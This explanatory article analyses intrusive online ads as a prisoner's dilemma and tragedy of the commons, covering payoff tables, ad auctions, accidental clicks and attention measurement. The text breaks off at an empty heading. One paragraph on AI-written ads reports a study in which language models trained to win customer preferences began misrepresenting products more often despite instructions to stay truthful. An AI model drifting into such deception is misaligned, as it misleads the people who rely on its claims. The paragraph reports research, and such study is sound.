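# Attention-grabbing online advertising as a prisoner's dilemma and a tragedy of the commons

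## What are intrusive ads, and which ideas from game theory are used to explain them?

An intrusive ad uses sound, motion, size, interruption or repetition to take attention the user did not offer. Websites carry many such ads, even though users dislike them and advertisers as a group might lose little if every ad became less intrusive at once. Writers on the subject usually explain this as either a prisoner's dilemma or a tragedy of the commons. The first idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and the second comes from the study of shared resources.

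### One page visit and the four parties to it

Suppose a user opens a newspaper's report of a football match. The first paragraph appears, and a box selling car insurance opens on top of it. The user closes the box. Further down, a film trailer automatically starts playing with sound. When the user scrolls away from the trailer, a banner for a phone contract stays across the bottom third of the screen.

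Google's *Desktop ad experiences*, a guide for website owners, defines all three formats. A pop-up blocks the main content of a page after that content has begun to load. An autoplaying video ad with sound starts without any action by the user, though Google exempts ads that run before or during a video relevant to the page. A large sticky ad stays in place as the user scrolls and fills more than 30% of the screen. The 30% threshold is a convention, and a banner that fills 28% can also annoy users. According to PPC Land's *Coalition for Better Ads*, the ad industry's own Better Ads Standards listed 23 disallowed practices as of September 2026, and these three are among the six that apply to desktop websites.

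Four parties take part in the visit. The user wants the match report and pays nothing for it. The advertisers (here an insurer, a film studio and a phone company) pay for a chance to be noticed. The publisher, meaning the owner of the website, app or channel, shows the ads beside or within its content. An intermediary, the ad exchange, auctions the empty space to advertisers while the page loads, and the user has no part in the bidding. Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC*, a law firm's summary of the American antitrust case over this trade, describes exchanges as marketplaces that collect and rank bids almost instantly. The Current, an advertising trade outlet, noted in its report of the same case that the exchange keeps a percentage of the winning bid for each ad shown. Other software firms work on either side of the auction, but the argument can be followed without them.

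Online ads are counted in impressions, each of which is one showing of one ad to one user, so the visit above produced three. A click, which is much rarer, occurs when the user follows the ad to the advertiser's own site. Advertisers usually buy impressions by the thousand, at a price called the CPM (cost per mille, Latin for thousand). If the phone company's banner sells at a CPM of $4, the visit earns the publisher 0.4 cents from that banner, less the exchange's cut, whether the user is interested or annoyed. An advertiser may pay by the click instead. At $2 a click, with one impression in 500 leading to a click, a thousand impressions bring in the same $4. Publishers differ in which method they rely on. The technology site Ars Technica, for example, sold its ads by the impression, according to Nieman Lab's *How Ars Technica's "experiment" with ad-blocking readers built on its community's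 affection* (2010).

These prices leave out some of the costs of the visit, such as the few seconds the user lost to the pop-up and the annoyance of the trailer. Economists call such a cost an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person who takes it. FREE's *The Externalities of Billboards*, an essay on roadside signs, gives the example of Wall Drug, an American shop whose highway advertising brought in customers but spoiled the view for everyone who drove past. Online ads also impose an externality on other advertisers. The phone company's banner reaches a user whom the insurer and the film studio have already distracted, and the phone company can neither charge them for that nor stop them. The games below are mostly about this harm among rival advertisers.

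### The prisoner's dilemma

The philosopher Steven Kuhn tells the standard story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025). Two suspects sit in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with the promise of early parole. If both stay silent, both get only token sentences on a firearms charge. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if they had both stayed silent.

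In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, the prisoners are two rival advertisers, "quiet" corresponds to staying silent, and "loud" corresponds to confessing. The table shows the first advertiser's results, and the game is the same for the second.

| | Rival is quiet | Rival is loud |
|---|---|---|
| **Advertiser is quiet** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **Advertiser is loud** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

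The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. In advertising, T > R means that a firm running a loud ad against a quiet one gains more from its rival than it loses through the ad's expense and the customers it annoys. P > S means that a firm facing a loud ad does better with a loud ad of its own than with a quiet one. R > P means that both firms do worse with two loud ads than with two quiet ones, because the loud ads cancel out and leave both firms with the expense and the annoyed customers.

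Going loud is then a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. In the table, T is higher than R, so going loud is better against a quiet rival, and P is higher than S, so it is also better against a loud one. Both players going loud is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both staying quiet is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain by getting louder.

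The argument depends only on the order of the payoffs that the letters represent, not on the size of the gaps between them. An advertiser does not need to know what its rival earns or trust the rival to be rational, because its own payoffs determine its best choice. Whether payoffs in real advertising follow this order depends on the actual numbers, and game theory does not guarantee it.

### The assurance game

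If loudness damages a brand enough that an advertiser would rather stay quiet as long as its rival does too, R rises above T, while P stays above S. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes an assurance game, also known as the stag hunt after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. In Kuhn's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0.

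Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Everyone is better off hunting stag, but the hunters may never reach that outcome. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to stay or leave expects an average of 2 from the stag and a certain 3 from the hare, and so chooses the hare. Restraint fails here because the hunters lack confidence in each other, even though neither would gain by leaving a partner who stays.

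In a prisoner's dilemma, a joint promise to keep ads quiet fails without a penalty, because each firm would prefer to break it even if the others keep it, whereas in an assurance game a believable promise is enough. Kuhn reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that some game theorists, among them Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, complain that people use the prisoner's dilemma too readily. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in a true prisoner's dilemma, so rational, selfish players won't reach it in a single round. The stag hunt may be a better description of situations where cooperation is hard but sometimes happens.

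### Hardin's pasture

The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a shared resource that occurs because each user gets the whole gain from taking more but bears only part of the loss. The name comes from the ecologist Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which takes its example from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. In the example, herdsmen share a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the proceeds from it, but all the herdsmen share the damage to the grass.

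Suppose ten herdsmen share the pasture, and each extra animal earns its owner 1 but destroys grass worth 1.5. The owner bears only a tenth of that loss, 0.15, so he comes out ahead by 0.85 and adds the animal. The other nine lose 1.35 between them, which leaves the group as a whole poorer by 0.5. Every herdsman has the same reason to add animals, so they all do until the grass gives out. Hardin later wrote in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons* that the gain is private and the loss is "commonized".

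Hardin's 1968 essay is about population, and most of it argues for limits on the freedom to have children, but it mentions advertising twice. Hardin lists unpleasant advertising signs among the things people discharge into a commons, next to sewage and fumes, and later complains that advertisers "muddy the airwaves of radio and television". In these passages the advertiser is a polluter who puts something bad into a shared space, unlike the herdsman, who takes something good out. Later writing about ads uses both comparisons, sometimes in the same paragraph.

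### How the two models differ

The prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons are different models, though people often use the names interchangeably. The prisoner's dilemma describes the choice each player faces and requires no shared resource, so two firms can be caught in one over prices or budgets. The commons model requires a resource that many people use, that nobody controls, and that gets worse with use. Its herdsman also chooses how many animals to graze, whereas the prisoner has only two options. The commons is therefore the more natural model for the number of ads, and the prisoner's dilemma for whether a given ad should be designed to grab attention.

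The mathematics differs too. Kuhn compares the pasture with a standard many-player dilemma, in which each person may pay into a common fund and everyone shares the proceeds. In that dilemma, a person gains the same amount by not paying, however many others pay. On the pasture, a person gains more by grazing when fewer others do, since only those who graze benefit from the better grass. Total welfare on the pasture also peaks well before everyone stays away, because an empty field feeds nobody. Applied to advertising, this suggests that a loud ad gains most where the other ads are quiet, and that the best number of ads is above zero, since many publishers would go unpaid without any.

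In the basic versions of both models, the players are advertisers or publishers, and users have no choices. Users' annoyance counts only if it changes what the players earn.

### Who first described ads this way

MediaPost's *Advertising's Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2007 column in an American trade publication, applied the game directly to loud ads, such as flashing banners, fake system error messages and television commercials louder than the programmes around them. Starting a shouting match "is the defect", the game theorist's word for confessing. The columnist argued that a loud ad does better whatever the rival does, because it stands out among quiet ads (T > R) and at least avoids being drowned out among loud ones (P > S). The columnist also claimed that everybody would win if marketers spoke only where people had invited them and only about things relevant to those people (R > P).

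The columnist gives no figures for any of this. To argue that shouting works, the columnist offers one example, the television commercials for a product called HeadOn, and says that every other commercial seems to whisper by comparison. That may show that people noticed HeadOn, but it doesn't show that the makers earned more than they would have from a quieter campaign, as T > R requires.

The columnist also misuses a term at the end, hoping that advertisers and publishers will arrive at the quiet, win-win outcome "by reaching advertising's Nash equilibrium". Under the definition of the game that the columnist quotes earlier, from Wikipedia, mutual defection is the only possible equilibrium, so the Nash equilibrium is the outcome in which everyone runs loud ads. The mistake matters because if quiet were an equilibrium, advertisers who reached it would have no reason to leave. Since it is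 not, somebody has to change the payoffs. The columnist proposes that publishers do this by acting as moderators, turning loud ads away, and earning a full price for the attention that a single advertiser then gets. Quiet might be an equilibrium of that new game. The columnist concedes, though, that publishers have a dilemma of their own, because the easiest way for them to earn more is to add more ads.

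Another of the column's complaints is that clients and agencies part so often that nobody can punish an agency that stops cooperating. Game theory supports this reasoning, because players who meet repeatedly can retaliate against a loud ad in the next round, and that threat may keep both quiet. *The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Role of Information in Setting Advertising Budgets*, by Corfman and Lehmann, reports experiments in which people set advertising budgets in a game of this kind. The subjects generally competed, but their choices also depended on what the opponent had done last time and on whether they expected the relationship to continue. The experiments did not test how loud the ads should be.

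MediaPost's *The Prisoner's Dilemma Facing Online Publishers* extends the idea beyond the advertiser's choice of volume to publishers who pour money into video and podcasts because their rivals might. It then turns to television budgets and the American ban on televised cigarette advertising in 1971. By the columnist's figures, tobacco companies' revenues fell by $221 million, the networks lost $220 million in cigarette advertising, and tobacco profits held steady. If that is right, the companies had been spending about as much on television advertising as it brought them, and the ban ended spending that no single company could have afforded to stop on its own. The example covers one industry over a short period, and the opinion column names no source for the numbers.

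In 2010 the technology blogger Gruber extended the dilemma to ad blocking, remarking that one site's reasonable ads cannot help it if other sites' bad ads drive users to software that blocks them all. Economists built formal versions of the dilemma. In *Shouting to Be Heard in Advertising*, by Anderson and de Palma, every advertiser would prefer less shouting. Unlike the simple dilemma, which has only one equilibrium, their market can have more than one, some with a few loud firms and some with many quiet ones.

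*Advertising Everywhere as a Collective Action Problem*, a 2024 post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, uses the comparison of an overgrazed common pasture to argue that there is objectively too much advertising, and points to the commercial breaks that Amazon added to its Prime Video streaming service. The comparison fits some of the post's examples badly. A broadcaster with exclusive rights to a match has what the post rightly calls a mini-monopoly, so if too many commercials drive viewers away from the match, most of the loss falls on that broadcaster. Too many ads on such a channel would be a sign of market power, whereas a tragedy of the commons requires many sellers to draw on the same viewers' patience at once.

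## What in the ad trade rewards ads that interrupt?

Intrusive ad formats can spread even if nobody means to annoy users. Advertisers pay for responses that software can count, and the software gives more space to the ads that produced them. The annoyance is either not measured or appears months later in another department's figures.

### Paying for what users notice

Advertisers who pay by the impression want to know that a person could at least see the ad. The usual test is viewability, which requires half of the ad's pixels to stay on screen for at least one second. IAB Europe's *Guide to Attention in Digital Marketing* attributes this rule to the Media Rating Council, a non-profit that audits audience measurement. A pop-up almost always passes because it opens on top of the text, while a banner at the foot of an article fails whenever the reader stops halfway. If half the readers reach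 the banner and advertisers pay $4 per thousand viewable impressions, a thousand visits earn the publisher about $2 from the banner and about $4 from the pop-up.

Ad sellers noticed this. In early 2018, AdExchanger's *Pubs, Ad Tech Firms Batten Hatches As Chrome Ad Blocking Deadline Nears* quoted Harry Kargman, head of the mobile ad firm Kargo, as saying that pop-ups were "by far the most successful ad format" by viewability, even though users resented them. Pop-ups had made up 30–40% of Kargo's business about three years earlier. Kargman was justifying a product his firm was about to drop, but his explanation fits how the viewability rule works.

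Payment by the click has a different weakness, which is that advertisers also pay when people click by mistake. *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!* (Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues, 2018) used data from Yahoo's mobile apps to measure how long users stayed on an advertiser's site after clicking. For most ads the times fell into three clusters, and the shortest centred on about two seconds, barely enough to see the wrong page and go back. Tolomei and colleagues warn that not charging for these clicks could severely cut the income of both the ad network and the publisher, at least in the short term, so they propose a discount instead. On one app, an accidental click that would have cost $1 would cost 75 cents.

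Kaplan and Shtoff (2023), in *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising*, estimated that 4.17% of ad clicks on Yahoo's network were accidental, meaning that the visit lasted under three seconds. The true share may be much higher, because the network had recorded visit times for only 13% of clicks and the calculation treated all the others as intentional. They attribute accidental clicks to users mistaking ads for articles and to poor or even malicious page design that places ads next to things people mean to tap. When they compared two campaigns in the same position on the same site, the overall click rates differed by 45.5% but the accidental click rates by only 6.1%. The comparison covers only two campaigns, both using "native" ads, which resemble the articles around them, but it suggests that accidental clicks depend more on the layout than on the ad.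 The publisher controls the layout and gains from a cramped one until advertisers notice and leave.

Charging for ads only when they lead to a sale would remove this reward. *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings* (2026) explains that some eBay sellers pay for an ad only if the item sells, at a percentage of its price. An accidental click therefore earns the site nothing. This suits a marketplace that handles the sale itself, but a newspaper cannot easily find out whether a reader who saw a film trailer later bought a ticket.

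### How the louder ad wins the auction

Advertisers who bid by the click may compete for the same space with others who bid by the impression, so the auction needs a common scale. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025), which takes LinkedIn's ad system as its example, gives a widely used formula:

expected revenue per thousand impressions = bid per click × predicted click-through rate × 1,000

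The click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click, and a machine-learning model predicts it from past behaviour. *AIE* (2024), a paper on such predictions, describes using them to rank ads as common practice on ad platforms. Suppose two insurers want the same ad space, one with a still image and the other with a flashing image that draws more clicks.

| | Still ad | Flashing ad |
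|---|---|---|
| **Bid per click** | $2.00 | $1.20 |
| **Predicted clicks per thousand impressions** | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Expected revenue per thousand impressions** | $2.00 | $3.00 |

The flashing ad wins, although its owner bid 40% less. The owner may pay less than the $1.20 it bid. Yahoo's network runs a generalised second-price auction, according to Kaplan and Shtoff, in which the winner pays just enough to keep its place. Here that is 80 cents a click, since 2.5 clicks at 80 cents match the rival's $2. The owner of the still ad can take the space back by bidding more than $3 a click, or by making the ad flash too, which costs much less.

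The flashing ad's advantage depends partly on what its extra clicks are worth. Suppose a genuine click is worth $2 to either insurer, and 1.5 of the flashing ad's 2.5 clicks per thousand impressions are accidents. A thousand impressions of either ad are then worth $2, and the average click on the flashing ad is worth only 80 cents. An insurer who knew this would bid 80 cents, and the two ads would tie. Better measurement by advertisers can therefore remove the reward for accidental clicks, but an intrusive ad whose extra clicks are genuine would keep its advantage, because the formula has no term for the annoyance of the 997 or so people who did not click.

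Some platforms add other factors to the ranking. Google considers the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it leads to, and better ads often cost less per click, according to its *About Ad Rank*. Meta also scores each ad's quality, partly from users' feedback, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*. These scores can hold back an ad that people complain about. But according to Google's *Ad Rank*, clickthrough is one of the factors Google considers when it estimates the effect of an ad's format, so a format that draws more clicks can still move an ad up the ranking.

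Accidental clicks also distort the predictions, because the model learns from them as if they showed interest. Tolomei and colleagues trained a model on non-accidental clicks only, and the ads it chose had a 3.9% higher click-through rate and brought in 0.2% more revenue. Other attempts at Yahoo to exclude accidental clicks went badly. Kaplan and Shtoff explain that a model that ignores these clicks predicts too few clicks overall and so loses auctions, since advertisers pay for accidental clicks too. Their own method removed accidental clicks from the record of what each user likes but kept them in the predicted total of clicks, and revenue rose by 1.18%. The method was meant to improve a revenue forecast, and they note that reducing accidental clicks was not its purpose.

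### The users who leave later

A publisher usually decides whether to keep a new ad format by showing it to a random group of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Extra clicks appear on the first day, but a user who is tiring of the site may take months to leave.

Most such tests are too short to catch this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. It cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. The specialists did not think that short tests usually lead to the wrong decision. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

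The exceptions they name are closely related to intrusive ads, though. One is "hyper-monetization" in games, where heavier selling raises revenue at first and then drives players away. Another is content quality. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off several quality filters, including those against clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show ads. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items than the comparison group, but after two years they were less active.

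A short test can correctly show that a louder ad format reduces visits and still lead a publisher to the wrong decision if it underestimates the loss. Suppose the format raises revenue per visit by 4% and the test finds 3% fewer visits. Total revenue is up by about 0.9% (1.04 × 0.97 = 1.009), so the publisher keeps the format. If the loss of visits later doubles to 6%, revenue ends up about 2.2% below where it started. Doubling is realistic. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment at the music service Pandora in which the effects of ad load after a year could be more than twice those at two months. The early figure is very tempting to accept because revenue per user can rise so much. In *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026), going from one ad to about six raised revenue per user by 43% while the number of active users fell.

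Ad salespeople may have little reason to consider an ad's long-term effects. *The Cost of Annoying Ads* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2013) describes a conflict within publishing firms between salespeople, who earn commission on any ad they sell, and managers, who care about the long-term growth of the audience. A salesperson on a 5% commission earns $500 from a $10,000 pop-up campaign. If the campaign drives away readers who would have brought in $15,000 over the next year, the firm loses more than it earned, but the salesperson keeps the $500. Managers could refuse such campaigns if they knew how much revenue the firm would lose, but the paper suggests that publishers ran annoying ads because this cost had always been hard to measure.

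The intermediaries are even less exposed to the loss. *Bad ads*, a blog post by the ad-measurement firm Singular, says that mobile game players hardly know that ad networks exist, so they blame a bad ad on the game or the advertised product. A network that avoided aggressive formats would report lower click rates than its competitors and lose the less careful buyers. The post calls the result both an arms race and a tragedy of the commons. Singular sells measurement tools to worried advertisers, but the post also quotes a vice-president of Unity, which runs a large network for ads in games, conceding that "we've all rendered experiences that have undermined game play".

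### Banner blindness and the next format

Users also adapt to ads. Goldstein and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment in which Drèze and Hussherr found that people rarely look directly at banner ads. Benway coined the term "banner blindness" for this. Once users have learned where the ads are and stopped looking there, an advertiser gains by placing ads elsewhere or in a form that is harder to ignore. Other advertisers copy the new format until users learn to ignore it too.

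Ordinary display ads often get fewer than one click per thousand impressions, according to *How Much Ad Viewability is Enough?* (2020). This low rate alone does not prove that people overlook the ads, since most people who notice an ad for car insurance do not need car insurance that day.

The history of formats partly fits the theory. The online magazine HotWired began selling banners in October 1994. A banner sat in a fixed strip, which made it easy to skip. Pop-ups followed later in the decade and opened in their own window, so the user had to at least close them. Around 2001 the camera seller X10 made pop-unders notorious. These ads opened behind the page and stayed there until the user closed the browser. By 2004 the main browsers were blocking both.

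Advertisers then put interrupting ads inside the page, where pop-up blockers could not remove them. A field experiment by Goldfarb and Tucker, summarised by Goldstein and colleagues in 2013, included intrusive ads that took over the whole screen, played music or covered the text. Facebook began testing silent autoplaying video ads at the end of 2013. AdExchanger's list of the most offensive formats in 2018 included autoplaying video with sound, sticky ads, and full-screen ads that the user had to scroll past.

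On phones, the interruption is often an overlay, a panel that slides over the screen. Singular's post describes a typical one in a game that offers a reward for watching an ad. A video runs for 20 to 45 seconds, and then a miniature game appears. The player's first tap on it opens a panel from Apple's app store, and the button that closes the ad is tiny, slow to appear, or both. One network told customers that it had shrunk the close button to keep users "more engaged". The post reports that click-through rates that used to be 2–5% now reach 10%, 15% or even 24%. These figures come from an industry insider, not a controlled measurement, and they are a poor measure of interest because the panel can register a click just by opening.

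Streaming services are the latest to run ads that interrupt. The Week's *The internet is being overrun by ads* notes that ads let these services offer a cheaper subscription and then charge viewers extra to remove the ads. In May 2025 Netflix announced interactive ads for 2026 that would run during breaks or when the viewer paused, and YouTube announced a system that uses AI to place ads at the moment in a video when viewers are most absorbed. Viewers who pause a film haven't agreed to see an ad then, and they have had no time to learn to ignore it.

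Banner blindness explains why old formats lose value better than it explains where new ones come from. Faster connections made video ads practical, and smartphones created a small screen that one ad could fill. Ethan Zuckerman, however, who wrote the code for an early pop-up at the web host Tripod, later said it was meant to separate an advertiser's name from embarrassing pages. Pop-ups also declined because browsers blocked them, not only because users stopped looking. The theory assumes only that users tire of each format and are not yet used to the next, and the record is consistent with that.

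### Does buying by attention reward quality?

Advertisers and ad sellers know that clicks and viewability are poor measures, and some now want to buy and sell attention itself. In May 2025, the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the trade body for online advertising, and the MRC published draft rules for measuring attention, followed by final rules that November, according to PPC Land's *MRC and IAB release attention measurement guidelines for advertisers*. IAB and MRC's *Attention Measurement Guidelines* (2025) defines viewability as the chance to see an ad, and attention as whether a person did see or hear it, and how deeply. It permits evidence from time on screen, scrolling and hovering, eye movements, heart rate, brain activity and surveys.

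Measuring attention could reward publishers for showing fewer ads. IAB Europe lists clutter among the things that affect attention, so a publisher that removed half its ads might charge more for the rest. But the same list includes audibility and duration, and an unskippable 30-second video with sound scores well on both. Users also hover over an ad while hunting for a tiny close button, so hovering isn't a reliable sign of curiosity. A faster pulse is also ambiguous, since IAB and MRC accept that it may indicate excitement or stress.

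The guidelines try to prevent this. They ask buyers to account for forced and unskippable placements when setting benchmarks, to measure attention to the surrounding content too, and to consider how chasing attention affects users' experience. They also warn that attention is not a measure of results and can even worsen them. Advertisers seem inclined to use it as one anyway. In Advertising Research Foundation figures that IAB Europe quotes, 75% of advertisers would use attention metrics to measure how well ads work, and only 37% would use them for planning. If advertisers pay for seconds of attention without checking sales, unskippable video will probably attract more spending than uncluttered pages, because adding seconds is easier than removing ads.

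### Ads in AI assistants and ads written by AI

OpenAI began selling ads in its chatbot ChatGPT in early 2026, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them by October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that the system infers what the user wants from several turns of conversation and then runs an auction. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a format that appears while the user waits for ChatGPT to generate an image, which interrupts less than a pop-up. AI can also write the ads, and training it on what audiences prefer repeats the ad trade's selection process at high speed. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches for electronics, asked simulated customers to choose between pairs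 of pitches, and trained the models on the winners. One model, Llama, also learned from the customers' comments. Its new pitches then beat its old ones in about 56% of comparisons, both with simulated customers and with human participants, who preferred them in 520 of 925 cases. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, even though its instructions told it to stay truthful. The other model, Qwen, hardly became more persuasive under the same training, but its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.27%. Neither model had been asked to mislead anyone, though the increases were small and the experiment did not measure how attention-grabbing the pitches were.

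## When is loud advertising a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether loud advertising is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much attention a loud ad takes from the rival and how much it destroys. There is no dilemma if both firms are better off when both are loud than when both are quiet, or if a loud ad puts off so many users that neither firm wants to run it. A few invented numbers can show the difference.

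### Two advertisers on one page

Suppose an insurer and a film studio advertise on the same page, and users give the two ads a total of 100 units of attention when both are quiet. A loud ad draws three times as much attention as a quiet one beside it. Loud ads also make some users leave or stop looking at ads, so the total falls to 80 if one ad is loud and to 60 if both are. A unit of attention is worth the same to both firms, and a loud ad costs no more to make than a quiet one.

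If both ads are quiet or both are loud, they split the total equally. If only one is loud, it gets three quarters. The table lists the insurer's payoff first.

| | Studio is quiet | Studio is loud |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurer is quiet** | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| **Insurer is loud** | 60, 20 | 30, 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 60, R = 50, P = 30 and S = 20. The insurer and the studio each gain 10 by going loud, whatever the other does. Both therefore go loud and get 30 each, when they would have got 50 each if both had stayed quiet.

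Now suppose users are less patient, so total attention falls to 60 with one loud ad and to 40 with two. Everything else stays the same.

| | Studio is quiet | Studio is loud |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurer is quiet** | 50, 50 | 15, 45 |
| **Insurer is loud** | 45, 15 | 20, 20 |

The insurer now loses 5 by going loud against a quiet studio, though it still gains 5 by going loud against a loud one. This is an assurance game, in which both firms can stay quiet if each expects the other to. If the insurer thinks the studio will stay quiet with probability p, a quiet ad brings it 15 + 35p on average and a loud ad 20 + 25p. Staying quiet is better only if p is above one half. If the studio's last three trailers were loud, the insurer may not be that confident.

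Expectations of this kind should not affect choices in a single round of a true prisoner's dilemma. But in Corfman and Lehmann's budget-setting experiments, subjects based their choices partly on what they expected their opponent to do. They also responded to market shares and to whether their profit goal was short-term or long-term. Either they were thinking about later rounds or they did not see the game as the dilemma the experimenters had set up.

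### The gain from standing out and the share of the damage

A loud ad benefits the insurer only in the first market, where it destroys less attention. In both markets, the ad raises the insurer's share of attention from a half to three quarters, a gain of 25 on the original 100 units. In the first market, it also destroys 20 units. The insurer now holds three quarters of the total, so it bears three quarters of that loss, or 15, and ends up 10 ahead. In the second market, the ad destroys 40 units, so the insurer bears 30 and ends up 5 behind.

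Loud advertising is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only if an advertiser gains more from standing out than it loses from its own share of the damage. The insurer does not count the studio's loss, which is 30 in the first market and 35 in the second.

The condition can be written for any degree of loudness. If a loud ad draws k times the attention of a quiet one, going loud against a quiet rival pays when

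share of total attention that survives one loud ad > (k + 1) / 2k

With k = 3, the right-hand side is two thirds. The first market keeps 80% of its attention and satisfies the inequality, while the second keeps 60% and does not. The right-hand side never falls below a half, however large k is, so an ad that halves the attention both advertisers depend on is never worth running against a single quiet rival, no matter how loud it is.

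A dilemma also requires that a firm facing a loud rival prefers to be loud too. With k = 3, this holds if the second loud ad leaves more than half of the attention that remained after the first. Suppose instead that users tolerate one pop-up but close the page at the second, so total attention is 80 with one loud ad and only 30 with two. A lone loud ad still earns 60 and its quiet rival 20, but two loud ads earn 15 each. Each firm now wants to be loud only if the other is quiet. This game is called chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. One firm will probably be loud and the other will stay quiet.

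### Why more advertisers make a dilemma likelier

As the number of ads on a page rises, each advertiser bears a smaller share of the damage it does. If the impatient users of the second market see ten quiet ads, each ad gets 10 units of attention. If one advertiser goes loud and total attention again falls to 60, its ad counts as three among twelve and gets 15 units. The advertiser bears only a quarter of the damage, compared with three quarters if it had one rival, so a loud ad that was a mistake on the two-ad page is now profitable.

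One loud ad among ten probably wouldn't destroy 40% of all attention, so the real temptation is likely greater. Suppose each loud ad destroys 4 units, so the total falls to 60 when all ten are loud. The first advertiser to go loud rises from 10 units to 24. Once all ten are loud, each gets 6, and any one that went quiet again would get about 2.3. Being loud is each advertiser's best choice at every stage, but they all end up with 40% less than they started with.

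With n advertisers, a loud ad among quiet rivals benefits its advertiser only if more than (k + n − 1) / kn of total attention remains. For k = 3, the benefit disappears if the ad destroys a third of all attention with two advertisers, 60% with ten, or about two thirds with very many.

Smith Brain Trust's *Super Bowl Creates Prisoner's Dilemma for Advertisers* (2015) reports that companies paying $4.5 million for a 30-second Super Bowl spot were showing more and more of their ads before the game. Showing an ad early loses the surprise but makes the ad familiar, and so easier to remember. David Godes, a marketing professor at the University of Maryland, suggested that fifty advertisers might be better off as a group if they all waited, but that each might gain by going early if the other 49 waited. His example concerns the timing of ads, not their volume, and he offered it as a possibility,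 without figures.

### Loudness as a budget

Firms can also choose how loud to be, for instance by buying more space, longer videos or more repetitions. The usual model of this choice is a contest that the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980. Each of n rivals spends money that it cannot recover, and its share of a prize worth V equals its share of the total spending.

If a firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its net gain is

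V × x / (x + Y) − x

One more dollar raises the firm's share by Y / (x + Y)², so the firm keeps spending until V × Y / (x + Y)² has fallen to 1, when the last dollar brings in exactly a dollar. Identical rivals all spend the same amount in equilibrium, which makes Y equal to (n − 1)x and the total equal to nx. Substituting these gives

x = V(n − 1) / n²

Each firm wins V/n and, after paying x, keeps V/n². The table shows the results for a prize of 100.

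| Number of rivals | Spending by each | Total spending | Net gain of each | Net gain of each if nobody spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| **4** | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 | 25 |
| **10** | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

As more rivals enter, each firm spends less but the group spends more, and ten rivals together spend 90% of what the prize is worth. They would divide the prize in the same way if none of them spent anything. Corchón points out in *The theory of contests* that this cannot last, because a firm that spent a tiny sum while the others spent nothing would take the whole prize.

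The Tullock contest is not strictly a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm's best level of spending depends on what its rival spends. If the prize is 100, a firm does best by spending 9 when its rival spends 1, 25 when its rival spends 25, and only 16 when its rival spends 64. The contest becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the two firms can choose only between spending nothing and spending 25. Each firm then keeps 50 if neither spends and 25 if both do, while a firm that spends alone keeps 75 and leaves its rival with nothing.

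A ban would benefit everyone in a contest between equals, like the rivals considered so far, but not always in a contest between unequal firms. Corchón shows that if one of two firms values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as the other does, it is better off with the contest than with an even split. If the prize is worth 300 to one firm and 100 to the other, the first keeps about 169 from the contest, compared with 150 from an even split. The second keeps about 6, compared with 50. A dominant brand may therefore not want quieter advertising, even if its smaller rivals would.

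In laboratory contests, people usually spend more than the formula predicts. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies and found significant overspending in 28 of them, with a median of 72% above the equilibrium. Overspending also increases with the number of players. In one of the experiments, by Lim and colleagues, it was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. At 230%, nine players competing for a prize of 100 would spend about 293 between them. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, note that analyses of the pooled data also link overspending to the number of contestants.

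Mistakes seem to explain some of this. In an experiment where the equilibrium bid was 22.5, subjects who had 60 to spend bid 29.3 on average, while those who had 40 bid 21.0. People who choose partly at random would bid more when they have more to spend, although the larger budget may also have made subjects feel richer. Some people also like winning. When Sheremeta offered subjects a prize worth nothing, more than 40% still paid to compete for it. Marketing departments have better information than these subjects, and a firm that loses money on every campaign will eventually notice, so the 230% figure should not be applied to advertising. But the experiments give no reason to think that real rivals would spend less than the model predicts.

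### What has to be true of the market

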